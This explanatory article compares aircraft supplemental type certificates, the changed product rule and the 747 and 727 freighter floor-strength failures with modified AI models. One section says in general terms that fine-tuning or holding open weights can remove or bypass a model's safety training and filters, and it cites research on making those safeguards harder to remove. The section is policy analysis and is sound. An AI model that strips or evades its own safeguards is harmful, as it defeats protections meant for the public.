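# Third-party modification of approved products: supplemental type certificates, firearm conversion, vehicle aftermarket rules and modified AI models

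## Approving a design, and what happens when someone else changes it

Third-party modification of an approved product is its alteration by someone other than its maker, after the original has passed whatever examination the law or the maker required. A workshop cuts a cargo door into an old passenger jet. A gun owner fits a small part to a pistol so that it keeps firing until the trigger is released, instead of firing one shot per pull. A garage rewrites the software that controls a diesel engine, and a start-up downloads another company's AI model and trains it further on its own data. In each case, people had some reason to trust the original product. A good deal of law, most of it older than AI, deals with how much of that reason still holds after the change and who has to prove it. Aviation law is the most explicit, so its terms are worth learning first.

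### Approval of a design

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft in the United States, approves an aeroplane design once, by issuing a type certificate, rather than putting every new aeroplane through a full set of tests. It separately checks that the factory can repeat the design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. In the second, the FAA sets the certification basis, which is the set of rules, with their dates, that it will use to judge the design. These are normally the rules in force on the day of the application. If they do not cover a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

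The burden of proof then lies with the applicant, who must submit the design, test reports and computations under *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of US federal regulations. The FAA has to find that the product meets the rules, or that something else about it makes up for any shortfall, and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. Except for gliders and some small, slow aeroplanes, the tests must include at least 150 hours of flying to show that the aircraft works reliably, or 300 hours if it has turbine engines of a type new to certificated aircraft.

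At the end of the process, the FAA approves the "type design", which consists of the drawings and specifications, the materials and manufacturing processes, the mandatory limits on maintenance, and any other data needed to judge later aircraft of the same type "by comparison". The scheme depends on that comparison because the evidence comes from a handful of test aircraft and applies to later ones only because they match. The regulator therefore needs proof that the tested aircraft are safe and that the others are the same.

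The FAA relies mostly on the factory for proof that each aircraft matches the approved design. It audits the manufacturer's quality system and issues a production certificate, which, as the FAA's *Production Certificates* explains, allows the holder to make duplicates of that design. Each duplicate then qualifies for its own airworthiness certificate, which covers only that aircraft, without further proof, though the FAA may still inspect it. Similarly, during testing, once an applicant has shown that a test aircraft matches its drawings, nobody may alter it before the FAA's own test unless the FAA agrees.

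A type certificate covers one design within stated operating limits, so it does not cover an aircraft that has been modified into a different design.

### Floats in place of wheels

Replacing a light aeroplane's wheels with floats lets it land on a lake and leaves the wings, engine and cockpit unchanged. But floats weigh more than wheels, and the extra weight reduces both the load the aeroplane can carry and its rate of climb, according to Pilotfriend's *Seaplane Characteristics*, a page on a website for pilots.

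Less obviously, floats also weaken an aeroplane's tendency to point into the airflow like a weathervane. This tendency comes from the tail fin, which provides a lot of side area well behind the centre of gravity, and long floats add side area in front of it. The FAA's *Seaplane, Skiplane, and Float/Ski Equipped Helicopter Operations Handbook* (2004) describes an extra fin fitted at the tail of some floatplanes to offset the added area. Fitting floats can therefore require a change to the tail as well.

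The original flight tests were done on an aeroplane with wheels. Once floats are fitted, the test figures for climb and take-off no longer apply, the finding on stability may be false, and the manual in the cockpit is out of date. Some of the old evidence still holds, such as the evidence for the engine, which has its own type certificate and whose design the floats do not change. An engineer can work out roughly which results still hold, because floats affect the rest of the aeroplane in ways engineers understand, through weight, shape and points of attachment, and each earlier result either depends on those or does not. Much of the skill in reviewing a modification lies in sorting the results this way without missing any.

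### What others can change in an AI model

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants are very large files of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as instructions, so although the weights define a model exactly, as drawings define an aircraft, a reviewer cannot tell from them what the model will do.

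Developers train AI models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from enormous quantities of text, images or sound, which can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer adapts the result to its purposes. Engineers often use "base model" to mean only the product of pre-training. In discussions of modification, the term is more useful if it means the model as its original developer released it, after all of that developer's training, because this is what a modifier starts from.

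Third parties can modify an AI model by fine-tuning or scaffolding. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training, usually on far less data than the original training. A hospital might, for example, train a general model on a large collection of radiological images. Scaffolding is software around the model that leaves its weights unchanged. It may give the model a web browser, a memory or the ability to run programs, or it may pass work between several copies of the model to carry out a long task step by step. Either method can make a model considerably more capable for little money. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term "downstream developer" for anyone who alters another developer's model by these or other means.

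Safeguards are measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Filters that check the model's inputs and outputs, and staff or software that monitor how customers use it, are outside the model.

Modifying an AI model can raise a problem similar to fitting floats to an aircraft. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons, tests it, and finds that it refuses. As Williams and colleagues point out, someone else could then override that training. The developer's test was honest, but its results describe the model before the change. An engineer can tell which of an aircraft's test results still hold after floats are fitted, but nobody can yet do this for a fine-tuned model. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on ordinary,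 harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards. A modifier acting in good faith may therefore not know that there is anything to re-test.

How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on how people access it. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. Customers can build scaffolding around the model, and some services let them fine-tune it, but the developer's filters stay in place and the developer can close an account. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable or bypass filters and other add-on safeguards.

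The only safeguards that travel with an open-weight model are those built into its weights, and fine-tuning can remove them. Researchers are trying to make them harder to remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which developers left text on biological hazards out of the pre-training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the dangerous material through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges this line of work promising but hard to make robust. Open-weight models are also only several months behind the best closed models, according to the *Singapore Consensus*.

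It is easier to prove that two copies are the same for AI models than for aircraft. A model file can be copied exactly, and any computer can check that two copies match at almost no cost, whereas an aircraft factory needs a quality system to show that its aircraft are the same. Unfortunately, an altered model is just as easy to copy.

### What "approved" means for an AI model

Frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, have no equivalent of a type certificate, because no regulator in the United States or the European Union examines and certifies their designs before release. Williams and colleagues suggest that a major modification might call for a new approval if regulators already required approval of the original model.

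Calling an AI model "approved" therefore means only that its developer released it after running its own tests, that the law attaches duties to it, or both. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models to give certain users information about them, and requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm) to evaluate them and protect them against cyberattack. Neither the developer's tests nor these legal duties amount to an official finding that the design is safe.

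Tests of AI models are also weaker evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably show how a system will perform in ordinary use. Someone who modifies an aeroplane starts from a well-documented case for its safety and has to redo the parts that the change invalidates. Someone who modifies an AI model may have no such case to start from, and has no certificate that could be revoked.

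### Five questions

Laws on modified products differ a great deal. Some permit a change on conditions, some ban it, and some hardly notice it. They are easier to compare if one puts the same five questions to each:

1. What kind of change triggers a review?
2. Who must apply for it?
3. What standard must the altered product meet?
4. Who answers for the product afterwards?
5. How does the authority find out about changes that nobody submitted?

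Aviation rules classify a change by its effect. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and every other change is major. The floats are a major change however cheap they were. This approach is somewhat circular, since somebody has to judge a change's effect to decide whether that effect should be examined. Proxies that are easy to measure avoid this problem, and Williams and colleagues consider several for AI, including the cost of a modification, the computing power it used and the quantity of data. But a short, cheap round of fine-tuning that strips out a model's safeguards would fall below a threshold based on any of these.

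Anyone who wants to make a major change to a certificated aircraft but does not hold its original type certificate must seek a supplemental type certificate (STC), which approves the changed design. A change so extensive that it calls for a substantially complete new investigation needs a new type certificate instead. A separate rule bars people from producing a part without approval if they know, or should know, that it is likely to end up on a certificated aircraft. Exceptions include standard nuts and bolts and parts that owners make for their own aircraft. Who bears the duty matters in practice because it determines whether an authority deals with one firm that sells a kit or with everyone who installs it.

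The standard in the eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates* applies to "the altered product", so it is not enough for the new part to be sound. An airplane fitted with flawless floats, for example, can still be a bad floatplane. A more lenient standard might require only that the change make nothing worse, while a stricter one might hold the entire product to today's rules, even if the original was approved under rules several decades old.

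In aviation, whoever holds the approval for a modification is responsible for it. The holder of an STC, like the original manufacturer, must report listed failures of what it makes, such as fires caused by a faulty system, within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred. Holders can also be given new duties for modifications that are already approved. When the FAA ordered safety reviews of the fuel tank systems on larger turbine-powered airliners in 2001, it required them from both the original manufacturers and the holders of STCs that affected the tanks. For certificates already in force, the manufacturers had until December 2002 and the STC holders until June 2003. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition in aircraft already in service, it issues an airworthiness directive (AD), a binding order to correct the condition on every aircraft of a given design or modification. Someone who knows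 the engineering has to supply the data for such an order, which a modifier who has gone out of business or never gave a name cannot do.

Unapproved changes are the hardest part for any authority, and aviation relies on the paperwork that surrounds each aircraft. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, a standard certificate remains effective only while maintenance and alterations follow the rules, so an owner who makes an unapproved major change risks losing the aircraft's legal right to fly. Each aircraft also has a registered owner, who must make it available for inspection on request. Few other products have such records. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 of them by early 2025, and Williams and colleagues note that many seem to be modified versions of earlier models. Those models are public, but when someone downloads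 an open-weight model and alters it on a private machine, nothing about the act brings it to an authority's attention.

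## How a supplemental type certificate is obtained

An American aircraft can be legally altered under a field approval, in which an FAA inspector approves the work on that aircraft alone. *If Clyde and Walter Had Only Known* (Ballenger, 2014), an article in the FAA's own magazine, describes how owners began adapting the standard light aeroplanes of the late 1950s and 1960s for pipeline patrols, fire control and small cargo. Many of these changes became too complex for a process with so little documentation. Most changes now need an STC, which requires more engineering evidence but can cover more than one aircraft. The holder may sell other owners the right to use it, a trade that Ballenger says became big business.

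Like a type certificate, an STC normally approves a design. Someone else has to check that the design suits each aircraft that receives it, which is one of the harder parts of the system.

### Minor, major, or too extensive for an STC

An applicant first classifies the change as minor or major. A minor change, one with no appreciable effect on airworthiness, can go ahead under an FAA-accepted method before the FAA has seen any data about it. For a major change, the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* requires the applicant to supply the data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, and certify that it has complied. The classification therefore determines how much the FAA sees before the altered aircraft flies, yet the FAA lets a manufacturer that changes its own design choose the classification.

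People disagree about which changes need an STC. After the FAA drafted guidance on the question in 2009, the Modification and Replacement Parts Association, a trade body, objected that the draft added uncertainty and seemed to require STCs for some changes that plainly did not need them, according to the aviation trade press report *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (AIN, 2010).

A change can also need review for reasons other than safety. Any voluntary change, minor or major, that may make a large airliner noisier is an "acoustical change", and similar provisions cover exhaust emissions and fuel efficiency. An STC applicant must meet those standards.

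An STC cannot cover a change that requires "a substantially complete investigation", according to the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*. That phrase is vague, but the FAA's guidance for applicants, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), gives a working test. A change exceeds the limit when most of the existing evidence no longer applies, because the methods that showed the old design's compliance cannot support an argument that the new design is similar. Examples include going from four wing-mounted engines to two and moving the wing from the top of the fuselage to the bottom. A series of smaller changes can also exceed the limit when taken together.

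This test measures a change by how much of the old evidence remains valid, so it works only if someone knows what that evidence was and what it depended on.

For major changes below this line, a company that holds the type certificate can either amend it or apply for an STC. Boeing sought an amendment for the 737 MAX-7, and the FAA (2026) issued the amended type certificate in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. Anyone else must apply for an STC. The rules in the eCFR do not require the original manufacturer's consent, and an applicant who meets the requirements is entitled to the certificate. The FAA chooses the applicable safety standards the same way for outside applicants as for the manufacturer.

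### Old rules or new ones

Aircraft designs stay in use for decades while the safety rules change, so the FAA has to decide which version of the rules an altered aircraft must meet.

According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), many changes made before 2000 did not have to meet the latest standards. The agency had become concerned about this by the time it proposed a reform in its notice *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (1997). Manufacturers were introducing fewer completely new designs and repeatedly changing old ones, so a design could change a great deal without ever having to meet the latest standards.

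The FAA adopted the reform, called the changed product rule, in June 2000. By default, the change and every area it affects must meet the rules in force on the date of the application. An applicant may use earlier versions if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant". Even for a significant change, earlier versions are acceptable for areas that the change does not affect, and for affected areas where meeting the latest rules would add little to safety or would be impractical. The applicant can never use versions older than the rules recorded in the original type certificate.

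A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or its principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA's guidance makes these criteria more concrete with long tables of typical changes that it has already classified. For transport aeroplanes, the category that includes airliners, they include the following:

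| Class | What the applicant must meet | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Needs a new type certificate | Four wing engines to two; high wing to low wing; all metal to all composite |
| Significant | Latest rules for the change and the areas it affects, apart from the exceptions | Passenger aeroplane to freighter; longer fuselage; design weight or thrust up by more than 10 percent |
| Not significant | Rules in the existing certification basis, if they are adequate | New cabin interior in a fuselage of the same length; steel brakes to carbon brakes; redesigned floor on its own |

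The redesigned floor in the last example is not significant by itself, but it is significant as part of a conversion from passengers to cargo, because the FAA assesses related changes as a group. This keeps an applicant from dividing a large change into pieces that each look harmless. Changes are related if one cannot exist without another. For example, an airline that wants more seats may need a longer fuselage, which adds weight and may therefore require more thrust, and all of these count as one change. If the airline installs new cockpit electronics at the same time, the FAA would assess them separately because they have a separate purpose.

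The FAA also counts earlier changes. Suppose an applicant proposes to raise an aircraft's weight by 5 percent, and previous applicants have already raised it by 4 percent and 3 percent without updating the certification basis. Under its guidance, the FAA treats the proposal as an increase of about 12 percent, which is above the 10 percent threshold in its tables. The total includes only increases since the last update of the relevant rules.

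Fitting floats to a landplane is a significant change by this test, because the original certification assumed that the aircraft would operate from land. But under a separate provision of the changed product rule, an applicant who alters an aeroplane of 6,000 pounds or less may generally use the rules in the aeroplane's original certificate, although the FAA can impose a later rule in an area where the change is significant. An applicant with a float kit for a small aeroplane can therefore avoid most of the burden of a comparable change to an airliner.

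Identifying the areas a change affects takes more judgement than identifying what the modifier has physically altered. Under the guidance, an area is affected whenever it needs a new finding of compliance, and areas include handling, evacuation and structural strength. If someone adds a fuel tank and new fuel-management equipment, the existing tanks may count as affected even if they are unaltered, because fuel now moves through the whole system differently.

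An applicant with a significant change can argue that the latest version of a rule would bring little benefit in a particular affected area. Years of service may show, for instance, that the existing design is already about as safe as the new rule would make it. An applicant can also argue that compliance would be impractical, using a procedure in the guidance that compares the safety benefit with the resources needed. Applicants can skip the classification by accepting the latest rules from the start, but those rules then become the starting point for later related changes in the same area.

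The resulting certification basis often combines rules of different dates. The FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificate* (2025) for a new cabin layout on the Boeing 757-200 has a reference date of September 2023. It keeps the rule versions recorded for the original 757, except for a list of individual rules for which the applicant showed compliance with later versions. One would expect this pattern for a new interior in a fuselage of unchanged length.

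An application for a supplemental type certificate expires after five years for transport aircraft and three years for other products. An applicant who needs longer must file again or choose a later application date, and newer rules may then apply. Without this limit, a firm could file early and keep that year's rules indefinitely.

Specialists still disagree about the central terms of the changed product rule more than 25 years after it took shape. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which the FAA chartered in 2024, recommends in its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) new or revised definitions of terms including "substantial change", "significant change", "affected area" and "impractical". An international group of aviation authorities told the committee that its earlier definition of a "product level change" was complex and imprecise, and that a revised definition might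 reduce the number of changes that count as significant. The committee then wrote a shorter definition.

The committee recommends changing the test itself so that the FAA no longer considers how the rules have changed since the original certification. Significance would then depend only on the aircraft's design and its earlier modifications. The committee also wants to clarify that changing only one characteristic, such as weight or thrust, does not make a modification substantial. Finally, it recommends updating the FAA's tables of examples, which probably do more than any definition to make the agency's decisions predictable.

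### Evidence, tests and designees

Once the applicable rules are settled, the applicant writes a certification plan explaining how it will show compliance with each one. Ballenger recommends that first-time applicants meet the FAA's certification office early, and that both sides agree on the plan before any formal testing. A plan is adequate if carrying it out successfully would show that the altered aircraft complies with every applicable rule.

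The applicant then gathers the evidence through calculations, ground tests and, where needed, flight tests. It must make every inspection and test necessary to determine compliance, and must let the FAA make any of its own. For each aircraft or part it presents for testing, it must also submit a statement of conformity, which states that the test article matches the drawings. Unlike the rules for a new type of aircraft, the STC rules set no fixed number of flying hours, so the amount of flying depends on the change.

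People outside the FAA do much of the checking. The FAA appoints technical experts, called designated engineering representatives (DERs), who may approve technical data on its behalf or recommend that the FAA approve them. A DER may be an employee of the applicant or an independent consultant. According to Ballenger, using designees gives the applicant more control over its schedule. The obvious objection is that a DER who approves a stress calculation may depend for a living on the company that submitted it.

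A DER's approval covers only the data within that person's field, and the applicant must still send the final data to the FAA project manager. The certification office grants the STC only if it decides that the data show compliance with all applicable rules. This review is meant to catch missing evidence as well as bad evidence, but it has sometimes failed. For example, the FAA approved a group of freighter conversions without evidence that the floors were strong enough.

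The FAA can also delegate authority to a company instead of an individual, under an Organization Designation Authorization. Some of these companies can issue STCs themselves, while the FAA supervises them and checks some of their work.

From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks, which let the FAA compare delegated checks with its own. Over eight months, the FAA (2026) saw comparable findings on production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, and it returned the task to Boeing from 20 July 2026. The result is reassuring about delegated checks on finished aircraft of an approved design, which resemble one another. It is much weaker evidence about designees who judge new designs, because each project differs from the last and two reviewers cannot alternate in the same way.

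### What the holder receives and owes

An STC consists of the FAA's approval of the change and the type certificate previously issued for the product, which still covers everything the change does not alter. An STC holder can obtain airworthiness certificates for modified aircraft and seek a production certificate to manufacture the change.

An STC includes the original type certificate but not the engineering data behind it. A modifier who wants the manufacturer's drawings and load calculations generally has to buy access to them or reconstruct what it needs through measurement and analysis. Title 49 of the U.S. Code makes an exception for abandoned designs. The FAA may release data it holds without the owner's consent if the certificate has been inactive for three years, a diligent search has not found the owner or an heir, and release will improve safety. The FAA can shorten the three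 years to deal with an unsafe condition. The exception also covers the data behind STCs, so a modification can still be repaired after the modifier has disappeared.

European law deals more directly than American law with cooperation between the modifier and the original manufacturer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues STCs under Subpart E of its Part 21, which has the same basic structure as the American rules but also requires the applicant to demonstrate its capability as a design organisation. The applicant must state whether it prepared the certification data itself or relied on an arrangement with the owner of the original data. If it relied on an arrangement, the type certificate holder must have no technical objection to the change and must have agreed to collaborate in keeping the modified aircraft airworthy. An applicant using only its own data does not need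 this agreement, so the rule does not give the manufacturer a veto.

Besides reporting failures within 24 hours, the American rules require the holder to report a defect that has left its quality system if it determines that the defect could cause such a failure, even if none has occurred. The holder does not have to report a failure that it attributes to improper maintenance or use. If an investigation shows that a defect in manufacturing or design data has made a part unsafe, the firm approved to produce it must tell the FAA, on request, what it has found and what it proposes to do.

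The holder must also supply maintenance instructions for the modification, called Instructions for Continued Airworthiness. For any STC with an application date after 28 January 1981, the holder must give each owner at least one complete set and make the instructions and later changes available to anyone legally required to follow them. Without them, a mechanic inspecting a modified wing would have only the original manufacturer's manual and might look in the wrong places.

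Finally, a holder who lets someone else use an STC to alter an aircraft must give that person written permission. By statute, nobody other than the holder may make a change based on an STC without the holder's permission. The requirement protects the holder's investment and also creates a document that links the altered aircraft to the firm that knows how the modification works.

Congress requires manufacturers, but not modifiers, to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The duty applies to anyone who holds or seeks a type certificate for a transport aeroplane, and it covers information such as the failure modes of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. A knowing violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The U.S. Code excludes STCs from the definition of "type certificate" that applies to this duty. An outside firm that adds such a system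 must still prove compliance and report failures.

### Several STCs on one aircraft

The FAA approves a modification against a baseline, which is one specific configuration of the aircraft. By the time an owner buys the modification, the aircraft may no longer match that baseline because earlier owners have modified it in other ways. The mismatch matters because two changes that are each safe on the original design can be unsafe together.

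Applicants must consider compatibility when they design a change, but they cannot foresee every combination. Ten modifications on one aircraft make 45 possible pairs, plus larger groups. The FAA therefore includes a condition in every STC that covers more than one aircraft, making the installer responsible for determining whether the change is compatible with the aircraft's existing modifications.

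The FAA's *Compatibility of Changes to Type Design Installed on Aircraft* (2016) gives installers guidance on how to do this and examples of combinations that can cause trouble. Several modifications that each add a little drag may together affect how the aircraft flies and how its autopilot controls it. The heat of a helicopter's searchlight can damage inflatable floats that another firm has mounted next to it. New seats and new emergency lighting can interfere with an evacuation. Equipment from different suppliers may draw on the same electrical system. This kind of interaction deserves particular attention because a Swissair jet lost in 1998 had an entertainment system installed under an STC.

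The FAA warns that two structural changes affecting similar areas can have a compatibility issue if they were approved under different rules, even if both are sound. Such a conflict may be visible only in the paperwork. For example, one change may have been approved under rules that assume cracks will grow and require inspections to find them in time, and the other under older "fail-safe" rules, which require the structure to survive the failure of a single part.

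An installer who cannot make the assessment should call in the STC holder or a DER. If the modifications conflict, the installer should tell the owner, and nobody may approve the aircraft for return to service until the conflict is resolved. This may require further alterations, new test data or different operating limits, with any FAA approval they need. The installer does not have to develop the solution, but must determine afterwards that the combination works. The guidance also recommends a fresh assessment whenever an aircraft changes role, for example from landplane to seaplane.

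This leaves the last safety check to the person who has the aircraft and its records, which is sensible because nobody else can see the particular combination of modifications. It is also the weakest point in the procedure. A repair shop may have no access to the engineering behind any of the modifications, and its judgement receives far less scrutiny than the STC application did. The owner is supposed to supply the aircraft's records, and if they are incomplete, the shop may not learn of an incompatible modification.

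### A passenger jet becomes a freighter

Mammoth Freighters' recent conversion of the Boeing 777-200 shows how much work a large STC can involve. Mammoth, which dates its founding to December 2020 and is backed by Fortress Investment Group, set out to turn used long-range passenger jets into freighters that cost tens of millions of dollars less than factory-built ones. The FAA issued the STC on 7 April 2026 (Lee and Luke, 2026, *FAA certifies Mammoth 777-200LRMF*).

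Mammoth's conversion adds a wide cargo door, a reinforced floor, temperature controls for the main deck and a pallet-handling system, according to FreightWaves' *FAA approves 1st Boeing 777-200 passenger-to-freighter conversion*. Mammoth also installs a rigid barrier in front of the cockpit to hold back the cargo at a force of nine times its weight (9 g). The FAA's tables describe almost exactly this package and classify it as significant. Cutting the fuselage and loading the floor with pallets changes how forces travel through the structure, and a cargo deck needs different fire protection from a passenger cabin. Mammoth therefore had to start from the latest rules for both the new parts and the areas that the conversion affected.

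The exceptions in the changed product rule did not cover everything Mammoth wanted. The FAA's public notice *Petition for Exemption* (2023) lists six provisions from which the company sought relief to support its STC. They concern seats and cabin safety, emergency lighting, access to exits, cargo compartments and oxygen equipment. The changed product rule lets an applicant argue for an older version of a rule, whereas an exemption, which is a separate legal route, frees it from a rule that would otherwise apply.

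At the peak of design work, Mammoth and its contractors employed about 290 engineers. The company originally signalled that it could start delivering aircraft in 2024. It announced the first flight of the converted 777-200 in May 2025 on Mammoth Freighters' *News* page, while FreightWaves dates the start of test flying to July of that year. By then, company officials had hoped to have the STC in June.

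Industry executives gave FreightWaves two main explanations for the delay, which also affected Israel Aerospace Industries' competing conversion of the larger 777-300ER. One was a shortage of parts after the Covid pandemic. The other was that the FAA had few people available to review structural changes to the 777 and had become very cautious after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the in-flight loss of a door plug from another 737 MAX. These accounts come from the applicants' side, and what looks like excessive caution to a company waiting for approval may have been ordinary scrutiny. But the delay does illustrate a drawback of examining each major change before use, because a company with a sound design has to wait when the regulator lacks reviewers.

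Mammoth Freighters is a Boeing licensee for the 777, according to its announcement. This formal relationship with the original manufacturer, which American rules do not require, gave it an advantage over many modifiers. Mammoth was also developing a conversion of the larger 777-300ER, which needed its own certification even though it involved much the same kind of change as the conversion of the smaller aircraft.

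Work on the 777-200 also continued after the April certificate. Aviation Daily's *Mammoth Receives 777-200LRMF Freighter Approval From FAA* (2026) gives a certified payload of 231,000 pounds and a range of 4,800 nautical miles, but Mammoth wanted approval for a higher payload. FreightWaves reports that to get it, Mammoth first had to show how it would remove the fittings and wiring of auxiliary fuel tanks that the freighter does not use. It also planned to fly an aircraft to Iceland to test automatic landings in 25-knot crosswinds.

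Other countries had to make their own checks. Mammoth's first customer was Qatar Airways, so the company next sought certification from the Qatari authority, and it planned to apply to EASA as well. British officials were to inspect the aircraft meant for DHL at Mammoth's hangar in Texas before adding them to the airline's licence.

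## Freighter conversions approved without evidence that the floors were strong enough

Mammoth had to show that the altered structure of its converted 777 could carry its cargo before the FAA would certify the aircraft. In the 1980s and 1990s, other firms converted Boeing 747s and 727s into freighters under STCs without adequate proof of this, and the FAA noticed only after the aircraft had been flying for years. It acted first on the 747s, issuing an airworthiness directive (AD 96-01-03) on 27 December 1995 that cut the maximum payload of ten aircraft from 220,000 pounds to 120,000. The FAA (1996) admitted in the directive that it had approved the STCs "in error".

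### Ten 747s

The FAA's Atlanta office had issued two STCs for the conversion in 1988, one for a cargo door and one for a cargo floor. To fit the door, the installer cut a 324-square-foot hole in the side of the fuselage. The office mistakenly believed that the design was identical to a 747 freighter conversion the FAA had already approved. Unlike that conversion, the design had no doublers (extra layers of metal that reinforce the fuselage skin) in front of the door.

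GATX/Airlog, a conversion company with no engineering staff, acquired the STCs from Hayes International, the engineering firm that had designed the conversion. In 1994 GATX/Airlog applied for a similar STC for a later version of the 747, and the FAA approved it based on the 1988 data. Two more STCs then raised the permitted payload on the assumption that the earlier data were sound, so five certificates depended on one mistaken finding.

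The mistake did so much damage because of how Hayes had shown compliance. *Gatx/airlog Company v. United States of America* (McKeown, 2002), the appeal judgment in a later lawsuit, describes the two methods available. Under the "original loads" method, engineers calculate the forces on the aircraft in various flight conditions, how those forces spread through the structure, and whether the structure can bear them with the required margin. Under the "equivalent strength" method, they compare each part of the new design with the matching part of an approved one and, if no part is weaker, infer that the whole is strong enough. Hayes used the second method, which is cheaper and quicker. But the inference fails if the designs differ in some way that matters, and the method does not produce figures for the forces inside the structure.

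In March 1988, Hayes's own engineers wrote a report containing more than 100 negative margins of safety, each marking a place where the structure was weaker than required. For one bad area they recommended a reinforcing strap, without any analysis showing that it would solve the problem. The FAA later inspected a converted aircraft and found that some of the straps were missing.

The agency discovered this in stages. Operators reported badly drilled holes near the cargo door, and in December 1994 the FAA ordered inspections and asked for the results. One aircraft had 216 misdrilled, open or badly placed holes. In August 1995 the FAA restricted loads on the centre section because the floor beams there were too weak. An operator then asked to use its own method of complying with a separate directive on ageing 747s, and the FAA's engineers recognised the wider problem while reviewing that request.

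Limit load is the greatest load an aircraft is expected to meet in service under the rules. The structure must bear 1.5 times that, called the ultimate load, without failing. For a 747 pulling out of a dive, the limit load is 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g), so the ultimate load is 3.75 g. With a full load of cargo placed well forward, the converted aircraft could bear only 55 percent of the ultimate load, or about 2.1 g. Measurements from ordinary service show that a 747 exceeds 2 g about once every 15,000 flight hours.

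One of the ten had already come close to structural failure in 1991, when its pilot pulled out of a dive at 3 g while carrying 163,800 pounds, well under the 214,300 pounds allowed. The FAA estimated that the loads had been only 10 percent below those that would have collapsed the fuselage. It later found that another 6,700 pounds of cargo near the front could have torn off the rear of the aircraft.

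Inspections could not make the aircraft safe, because the floor beams and fuselage skin would fail by buckling, which gives no warning. The FAA considered ordering reinforcement but could not say what would be adequate, since nobody had calculated the internal loads. It also considered a lower speed limit, but a limit low enough to restore full strength would have been close to the aircraft's stall speed. This left payload as the main thing it could restrict. Operators carried about 150,000 pounds on an average flight. They told the FAA that they would withdraw all ten aircraft by the end of January 1996.

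### The 727 review

The FAA suspected that the problem went beyond the 747, because some of the same companies had used similar methods to convert 727s. It formed a team of its own engineers to review more than ten STCs held by FedEx, Pemco, Aeronautical Engineers and ATAZ. Over 300 aircraft had undergone these conversions, and more than 32 operators worldwide were flying them, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 727 Series Airplanes* (1997).

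Between September 1996 and February 1997 the team visited workshops in Alabama, Washington state and Florida. On every aircraft it inspected, the cargo deck rested on the original, unreinforced passenger floor beams. The team then searched the documents that the firms had submitted for approval and found no data showing that these beams could safely carry freight.

After conversion, the permitted load on the floor beams was about 2.6 times as high, although the floor stayed the same. A typical cargo container weighed up to 8,000 pounds loaded and was 88 inches long, so it put up to about 90 pounds on each inch of the aircraft's length. The limit when the same aircraft carried passengers was 34.5 pounds per inch.

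A higher load does not by itself prove that a floor is too weak, because the original might have had strength to spare. To find out, the team calculated the margin of safety:

margin of safety = (allowable stress ÷ applied stress) − 1

Allowable stress is the most stress a beam can take. Applied stress is the stress the beam would experience in the worst conditions the rules specify, multiplied by the safety factor of 1.5 that separates limit load from ultimate load. A result of zero means the beam just meets the rules, and a negative result means it falls short.

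The team expected the worst condition to be a down gust, a sudden downward movement of air. The aircraft drops, the containers tend to stay where they are, and the locks that hold them pull the floor beams upward. The failure of a single beam could bring down the aircraft. Severe bending could be enough, because fuel lines and flight control cables pass through small holes in the beams.

For this case, the margins were between about −0.55 and −0.63, meaning that the allowable stress was only 45 to 37 percent of the applied stress. If the stress in a beam rises roughly in proportion to the cargo, the container's weight must be cut from 8,000 pounds to between 3,000 and 3,600 pounds. The FAA arrived at about 3,000 pounds, or 2,700 beside the cargo door, which is about what the floor had carried with passengers on board. A load of 34.5 pounds per inch over 88 inches also comes to about 3,000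 pounds.

The industry asked the FAA to drop the safety factor of 1.5, which would have raised the limit by half, to about 4,500 pounds. The FAA refused. The factor has to cover emergencies in which a pilot exceeds the design limits, as well as corrosion, fatigue and calculation errors. Most of the converted 727s were near or past their design life of 20 years, and an earlier directive let mechanics grind away up to 10 percent of a floor beam's thickness to remove corrosion without further repair.

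### The dispute over the risk

The FAA proposed payload limits for the 727s in July 1997. The four final directives, one for each STC holder's conversions, took effect in February 1999. For much of that time, operators and STC holders argued that the danger was too remote to justify immediate limits.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 727 Series Airplanes* (1999) describes a risk assessment FedEx submitted, which put the probability of a catastrophic event at one in 300 years. FedEx counted five reports of gusts beyond the federal threshold in about 50 million flight hours on American domestic 727s. It doubled that number to allow for errors, which gave one such gust per 5 million hours, and then considered how often one would strike an aircraft carrying two heavy containers side by side.

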